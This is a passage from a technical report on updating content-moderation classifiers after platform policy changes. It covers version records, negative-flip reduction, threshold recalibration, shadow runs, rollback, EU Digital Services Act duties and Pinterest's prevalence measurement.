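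The same arrangement does little for an exemption, because the labeler already clears most of the exempt posts that reach it. If the old classifier can remove posts on its own, the patch has to send posts that resemble exempt examples to the labeler, even when the classifier is confident that they are violations. Some real violations would then stay up a little longer while they wait for the labeler.

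The patch should end once the retrained classifier is in service. After that, the extra library of examples adds little, and a later policy revision could make those examples outdated without anyone noticing.

### When a method can replace distillation

CoPE is the most plausible permanent replacement for the distilled classifier. A service with moderate traffic, a few clearly worded policies and mostly English text could run it on every post and have no distilled classifier to update. So could a site that lets each community set its own rules, because one model can serve every community, while distillation would require training data for each. On a very large service, or one with dozens of policies, a distilled classifier is still the better choice for most of the traffic because of the cost per post. The same applies to other policy-reading models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

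CaseLaw could replace a classifier on a platform that often makes narrow changes to rules about subtle content and employs moderators who can maintain the library. Its test on exemptions is encouraging, but without figures for speed or for the search, planning to use it for all traffic would be risky. It seems better suited to a second stage, where it would process far fewer posts. Class-RAG's verdicts rarely changed from unsafe to safe, so it is easier to justify as a quick way to enforce a new ban than as a permanent system.

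Correcting verdicts makes the most sense for a classifier that a platform didn't build and can't easily retrain. A team that owns a small distilled classifier can retrain it in about a day once the new labels are ready. The retrained classifier can learn features for the revised rule, whereas a probe can use only the information that the old classifier retains.

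## Versioning, release checks and rollback

A retrained classifier can enforce the new rule well and still get posts wrong that the old one got right. A team therefore needs a way to compare the two before release and to restore the old one afterwards if necessary. Both depend on a record of which version of each component produced each verdict.

### What a version record contains

The table gives an example for one post that the invented platform removed after banning the sale of prescription drugs. The classifier scored the post 0.97.

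| Component | Entry for this removal | What the platform loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Version 2 | It can't tell which rules applied that day |
| Labeler | Prompt 2.3, model snapshot of 15 January | It can't tell a change of model from a change of text |
| Gold set | Version 2.1 | It can't repeat the test that the labeler passed |
| Training labels | Version 2.0, with version 1.0 kept beside it | It can't find stale labels or retrain the old classifier |
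| Classifier weights | Release 14 | It can't recompute the score |
| Thresholds | Remove at 0.95, escalate at 0.40 | It can't explain why the score led to removal |
| Stored decision | None used | It can't tell whether a model scored the post or the system copied an earlier verdict |

The platform can store just the score, the classifier release number and a reference to any stored decision with each post. The team can use the release number to look up the weights, thresholds and training labels, and can trace the labels to the prompt, model, policy text and gold set. If nobody recorded which labels trained release 14, the team can still recompute the 0.97 score but can't tell whether stale labels contributed to it.

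Facebook had a similar problem when it lost its guidance on prison conditions for three years and couldn't count the posts it had removed during that time. A record of the guidance behind each decision would at least have narrowed the search for those posts.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so the platform can't reproduce the model's labels from version numbers alone and has to store the labels too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest does this in its daily measurement of how often users see violating content, keeping the labeler's outputs with the versions of the prompt, policy and model.

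The record should also list the saved version and the enforced version separately. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway for companies' use of language models, which shows administrators both versions. If a component fails to load a new revision, it keeps the last good one. That avoids an outage, but on a moderation platform it would create version skew, which administrators could detect by comparing the two version numbers.

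### Pinned and moving versions in vendors' products

A platform that uses a vendor's classifier depends on the vendor for part of this record. OpenAI offers its moderation model under two names, omni-moderation-latest and the dated omni-moderation-2024-09-26. Its *omni-moderation* page describes dated snapshots as a way to keep the model's behaviour consistent. OpenAI plans to continuously upgrade the model behind omni-moderation-latest, and warns that customers may need to recalibrate their own rules if those rules rely on the model's scores.

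When OpenAI upgraded its moderation model in September 2024, it calibrated the new model's scores to reflect how likely content is to match a category, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. A customer who had been removing posts that scored above 0.8 therefore had no reason to expect the same posts to score above 0.8 afterwards. Keeping to a dated version is only a temporary solution, since OpenAI has marked an older snapshot, text-moderation-007, as deprecated.

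OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives category definitions and test results for that dated version of the model. The area under the precision-recall curve ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Customers can't edit the definitions, so a customer that revises its own policy can only change how it uses the scores.

Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, lets customers configure "guardrails" that check prompts and responses. Customers edit a working draft and then freeze it as a numbered version, which their application calls. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes how they can compare versions in a test window and switch between them. A version is a snapshot of the guardrail's configuration and does not necessarily freeze the models behind it. AWS's *Create a version of a guardrail* shows that the interface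 returns the guardrail's identifier and version number, which a customer can store with each verdict.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety comes closest to a distilled classifier, because it trains a model for each custom category from a definition and examples. Microsoft's *Quickstart* explains that any change to the name, definition or examples creates a new version, and that training takes about five to ten hours. The service also returns a link to a snapshot of the training examples. But *Custom categories (preview)* listed a limit of three versions per category in late 2024. Under that limit, a customer has to delete an earlier version to make a fourth, and can no longer return to the deleted one.

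### Separate tests for changed and unchanged items

The release checks are two tests on the gold set, then threshold recalibration, a shadow run and a gradual release. Each later step exposes more traffic or more users to a possible fault, so it makes sense to find faults early.

The first test uses the items whose labels the experts changed, and the second uses the rest. As with the labeler, a combined score could hide a failure to apply the revision.

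The second test looks for negative flips, items that the old classifier labelled correctly and its replacement labels wrongly, although the policy on them did not change. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate on *N* items as

NFR = (1/N) Σ 1(ŷ_old = y and ŷ_new ≠ y),

where *y* is the correct label, *ŷ* is a model's answer, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of items the old model got right instead, so rates from different papers aren't always comparable.

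A classifier can improve overall and still produce many negative flips. If the invented platform's new classifier corrects 2,000 of the old one's 5,000 daily errors and makes 1,500 new ones, the total falls to 4,500. But the platform now misjudges 1,500 posts a day that it used to handle correctly, and their authors may well notice.

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) suggests testing for flips on development data or on a set of critical cases. A moderation team's critical cases could include news reports about violence and posts that reviewers restored after an appeal.

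### Reducing negative flips

Flips occur even when a model's training data and design stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of images, but on 10.4% one was right and the other wrong. Replacing one with the other would therefore produce a negative flip rate of about 5.2%.

Their remedy, focal distillation, trains the new model to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right:

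L = L_CE + λ Σ [α + β · 1(ŷ_old = y)] · D(new, old).

Here *L_CE* is the cross-entropy loss, *D* measures the distance between the two models' outputs, and *λ* sets the strength of the whole penalty. Every example has weight *α*, and those the old model got right get an additional weight *β*. When Yan and colleagues trained the same design twice on ImageNet, a large image collection, the penalty cut the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

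The method could suit a policy revision if *y* is the corrected label and *α* is zero. The old classifier's verdicts on items whose labels changed then count as mistakes, and the method does not train the new classifier to copy them. A plain penalty for departing from the old classifier would discourage these corrections. But if an item still has its outdated label, the old verdict counts as correct, and the method reinforces the old rule.

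Averaging several models reduced the rate further, to 1.70%, but required 187 million parameters instead of 12 million. *ELODI* (2022) rejects such ensembles for large services because they multiply the computation needed for every verdict, and instead trains a single model to imitate an ensemble.

For text, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, fine-tune the old classifier on the updated data and then average the old and new weights:

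θ = αθ_old + (1 − α)θ_new.

On three datasets this produced up to three times fewer negative flips without losing the new model's gain in accuracy. But in those experiments the team only added examples or classes, and the old labels stayed correct. After a policy revision the old weights contain the old rule, so a large *α* could bring back the verdicts the revision was meant to change. A team would have to choose *α* by checking the changed and unchanged items separately.

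A revision that adds a category needs a different method, because the classifier has to fit a new class among the existing ones. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, add a fixed bonus to the new classes' scores during training and remove it afterwards. The model has to learn the old classes more firmly to choose them despite the bonus. It also learns from both the old model and a separately trained new one, so that it doesn't neglect the new classes. On ImageNet, the flip rate fell from 9.15% to 6.09%, with almost no change in overall error.

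Some flips will remain, and it would help to know which posts they affect. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of flips in updates of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. No signal worked best on every task, but the new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, the task most like labeling. They suggest sending risky items back to the old model. After a policy revision, this would apply the old rule to some posts, so it seems safer to send doubtful posts to the labeler.

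*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes another approach, which trains a model to minimise error while keeping the flip rate below a fixed limit. A platform could use such a limit as a release standard, for example no more than 10 negative flips among 2,000 unchanged items.

### Recalibrating the thresholds

A retrained classifier may score the same posts higher or lower than its predecessor, so the old thresholds may no longer suit it. The gold set is a poor basis for new thresholds because it contains far more violations and borderline posts than live traffic does.

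To keep wrongful removals near 1,000 a day, the invented platform needs a threshold that about one in a thousand permitted posts exceeds. It can score 20,000 random permitted posts and set the threshold just below the twentieth-highest score. With only 20 posts above the threshold, the true number of wrongful removals could be from about 600 to 1,500 a day, so a larger sample is worth using. The team then repeats both gold-set tests, since a new threshold affects verdicts on both changed and unchanged items.

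### What a shadow run can find

The informative posts in a shadow run are those on which the old and new classifiers disagree. The labeler can sort them by reading each one under both policy texts. Suppose the classifiers disagree on 5,100 posts in a day. On 1,600 of them, the labeler's verdict changes with the policy text, so the revision probably explains the disagreement. On the other 3,500, its verdict stays the same, matching the new classifier on 2,000 and the old one on 1,500. Those 1,500 are probably negative flips, and experts should read a sample of them in case the labeler is wrong.

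Some evidence from outside moderation suggests that shadow runs find faults that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software updates for AI agents that act in physical environments. In each round, the shadow stage found on average 17 cases of behaviour drifting from policy that isolated tests had missed. It also found 8 cases of unstable retries, a fault that appeared only under live timing.

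A shadow run can't show how users will respond. The platform records the verdicts without enforcing them, so users don't appeal against them or reword posts to avoid them.

### Gradual release and a condition for withdrawal

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends releasing prompt changes to 5–10% of traffic first, watching for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back at once if quality falls. A moderation platform can choose posts for the trial at random, which gives a fair comparison, but two users can then post the same thing and get different verdicts. Dividing traffic by region avoids most of this, though a fault that affects only one language may stay hidden until the release reaches a region where people use that language.

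Appeals come in too slowly to reveal a faulty classifier while it handles only a small share of traffic. Say the old classifier removes 9,000 posts a day, 1,000 of them wrongly, and a faulty replacement would remove 10,000, 2,000 of them wrongly. On 5% of traffic, the replacement would make about 100 wrongful removals a day instead of 50. If users appeal 5% of wrongful removals, the platform would receive about five of these appeals a day instead of two or three.

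Experts can detect the difference by reading 200 of the new classifier's removals. They should find about 22 mistakes if the classifier is as good as the old one and about 40 if it has the fault. The team could decide to withdraw the release if the experts find more than 30. This rule would reject a sound classifier about 4% of the time and accept the faulty one about as often. Writing the rule down beforehand matters because a team that has spent weeks on a release will tend to excuse a bad result.

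The sample measures only wrongful removals. For a new ban, the team also needs a condition on missed violations, measured on a random sample of posts that the first stage didn't escalate.

### Why rollback is uneven

Returning the labeler to an earlier policy takes little more than restoring the old prompt. But if the platform calls the model by a name that is reassigned to newer versions, the old prompt may now run on a newer model and produce different labels.

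To roll back a classifier, the team has to restore both its old weights and its old thresholds. Restoring only the weights would apply the new thresholds to scores they weren't designed for. The team also has to delete any verdicts that the faulty classifier left in a cache or matching bank, or the system will keep reusing them.

If the platform overwrites its training labels, it can't recover them exactly. It can rerun the labeler with the old policy text, but if 1% of the labels come out differently, about 5,000 of the 500,000 won't match the originals. Corrections that experts made by hand are also lost. Storing the new labels in a second column avoids the problem and takes only a few megabytes.

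Rolling back a single stage can also leave the stages following different versions of the policy. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant whose operators can locate a fault and roll back only the affected component. This works when the components don't have to share a policy. If a moderation platform restores the old classifier after a new ban but leaves the new text in the labeler, it returns to the weak enforcement it had before retraining. If it restores only the labeler's old text, the new classifier keeps escalating posts that the labeler now permits. If the classifier can remove posts on its own, it will also take down content that the restored policy allows.

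### Withdrawing a classifier or a policy

A faulty classifier is a technical failure, and the policy stays in force while engineers repair the classifier. Withdrawing the policy, however, changes the rules again. The table shows what each case requires after a new ban.

| Component | The classifier is faulty | The platform withdraws the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text and labeler prompt | Stay at version 2 | Return to the old wording, as version 3 |
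| Classifier | Previous weights and thresholds | Previous weights and thresholds |
| Training labels | Keep version 2 and look for the cause of the fault | Restore version 1 and label newer items under the old wording |
| Stored decisions | Delete the faulty classifier's verdicts | Delete verdicts based on the ban |
| Removed posts | Review the faulty classifier's removals | Review all removals under the ban |

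The restored policy needs a new version number even if it has the same wording as version 1. Otherwise, no one could tell from the records whether the platform allowed a post before the ban or after lifting it.

### Posts already published or removed

A platform that adds a ban must decide whether to apply it to older posts. YouTube applied its 2020 rule on election fraud only to videos uploaded from the day of the announcement, so it didn't need to search its archive. If the invented platform applies its ban to the past year, it has 365 million posts to check. At 0.019 seconds each, a small classifier would need about 80 days on one chip, or 8 days on ten. If the classifier passed 2.5% of the posts to the labeler, those 9.1 million calls would cost roughly $2,500 to $11,600 at the prices used earlier. The platform could start with the posts that people still view and check the rest only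 when someone opens them.

When a policy change exempts some content, the platform would need to check the posts it has already removed. If it keeps removed posts for 90 days and removes 8,550 a day, it has about 770,000, including 154,000 that the new policy permits. With a labeler that identifies 90% of the exempt posts, it would restore about 139,000 of them. If the labeler also wrongly cleared 1% of the other posts, about 6,200 violations would return, so the platform may want a second check before restoring anything. If it recorded the clause behind each removal, it can check only the posts removed under clauses that changed.

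Removals under a rule that has since been dropped were correct at the time, so a platform may reasonably leave those posts down. Keeping the penalties is harder to justify, particularly if an old strike still counts towards suspension. But posts wrongly removed by a faulty classifier never broke any version of the rules, so the platform should restore them and cancel any penalties without waiting for appeals.

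### What the EU Digital Services Act requires

In practice, online services need some of these records to comply with the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022. Article 14 requires them to describe their moderation rules and tools, including any use of algorithms, in their terms. They must also inform users of significant changes, though the article doesn't set a notice period.

Article 17 requires a hosting service to give affected users a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts their content. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, disclose whether the service used automated means, and explain how the user can challenge the decision. If the service relies on its own terms, it must identify the rule and explain why the content breaks it. Deceptive commercial content posted in high volume is exempt.

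Version skew makes this duty harder to meet, because an outdated classifier may remove a post that no current rule forbids. Even an up-to-date classifier returns only a category and a score, which don't explain much. The platform could have the labeler read each post before removal and name the clause it breaks, which would take only about 9,000 calls a day. If the labeler found no such clause, the post could go to a person.

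Article 20 gives users of all but the smallest online platforms at least six months to complain about a decision, and staff must supervise the responses to complaints. The platform must reverse its decision if a complaint shows that the content is compatible with its terms. The article doesn't specify whether this means the terms at the time of the removal or those in force when the user complains. A reviewer needs both versions to notice when the choice between them changes the outcome.

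### Pinterest's independent measurement

Release checks compare classifiers with each other and with a gold set. To find out whether users see less violating content, a platform needs a measurement that doesn't depend on what its classifiers catch. Dobi and colleagues describe a system that has run daily at Pinterest for more than a year. It estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content:

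θ = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j,

where *C_j* is the number of views of item *j* that day, and *Y_j* is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't.

Each day the system draws a random sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The estimate corrects for those chances, so if two items have the same number of views and one is ten times as likely to be sampled, that one counts a tenth as much. With the risk score, the sample contains 6 to 11 times as many violations as it would if items were sampled by views alone. The score affects only which items are sampled, and a language model decides which of them are violations by reading the policy.

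This design can still work with an outdated classifier. If the risk score comes from a model trained before a new ban, the sample will contain few newly banned items, but each will get more weight in the estimate. In a simulation, severely weakening the score shifted the estimate by less than 0.3% but widened the uncertainty range by 63%.

Errors by the labeler do more damage. If it catches a share *r* of violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of permitted items, the measured prevalence is

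θ_measured = rθ + f(1 − θ).

If the true prevalence is 0.1%, a labeler that catches 90% of violations (*r*) and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content (*f*) gives an estimate of 0.19%, almost double the true figure. Pinterest therefore tests the labeler against an expert-labelled gold set and the majority vote of three people before it launches a metric. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample. If they find too many false alarms, the team can correct the estimate by solving the equation for the true prevalence, θ.

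Pinterest doesn't use its prevalence labels to remove content, and it keeps the labeler separate from its enforcement models. If a platform used the same labeler for measurement and enforcement, the measurement would be less independent, because a misread policy clause would affect both in the same way. Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

### Keeping prevalence comparable after a revision

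Pinterest counts violations under the policy in force on each day, so a new policy version changes what its prevalence figure measures. If a platform's measured prevalence rises from 0.100% to 0.130% in the week it bans something new, some or all of the increase may come from the new ban.

Labelling one sample from after the change under both texts separates the effect of the wider definition from any change in what users see. If θ₁ and θ₂ are prevalence under the old and new policies,

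θ₂(after) − θ₁(before) = [θ₂(after) − θ₁(after)] + [θ₁(after) − θ₁(before)].

If the later sample has a prevalence of 0.095% under the old policy, the new definition added 0.035 percentage points, while prevalence under the old policy fell by 0.005 points. Labelling the sample under both policies doubles the labeler's work for that day, but it avoids the random differences between two separate samples.

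The double labeling can give misleading results. If the new prompt raises the labeler's false-alarm rate by 0.02 points, more than half of the apparent 0.035-point step is labeling error. Experts need to check the items whose two labels differ, especially those with many views.

The platform could extend the new series backwards by multiplying the old figures by 0.130/0.095, or about 1.37. That is accurate only if newly banned content always made up the same proportion of what users saw. If the platform still has the content of samples from earlier dates, it can relabel them under the new text, which doesn't require this assumption. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest periodically relabels past data to keep its figures comparable.
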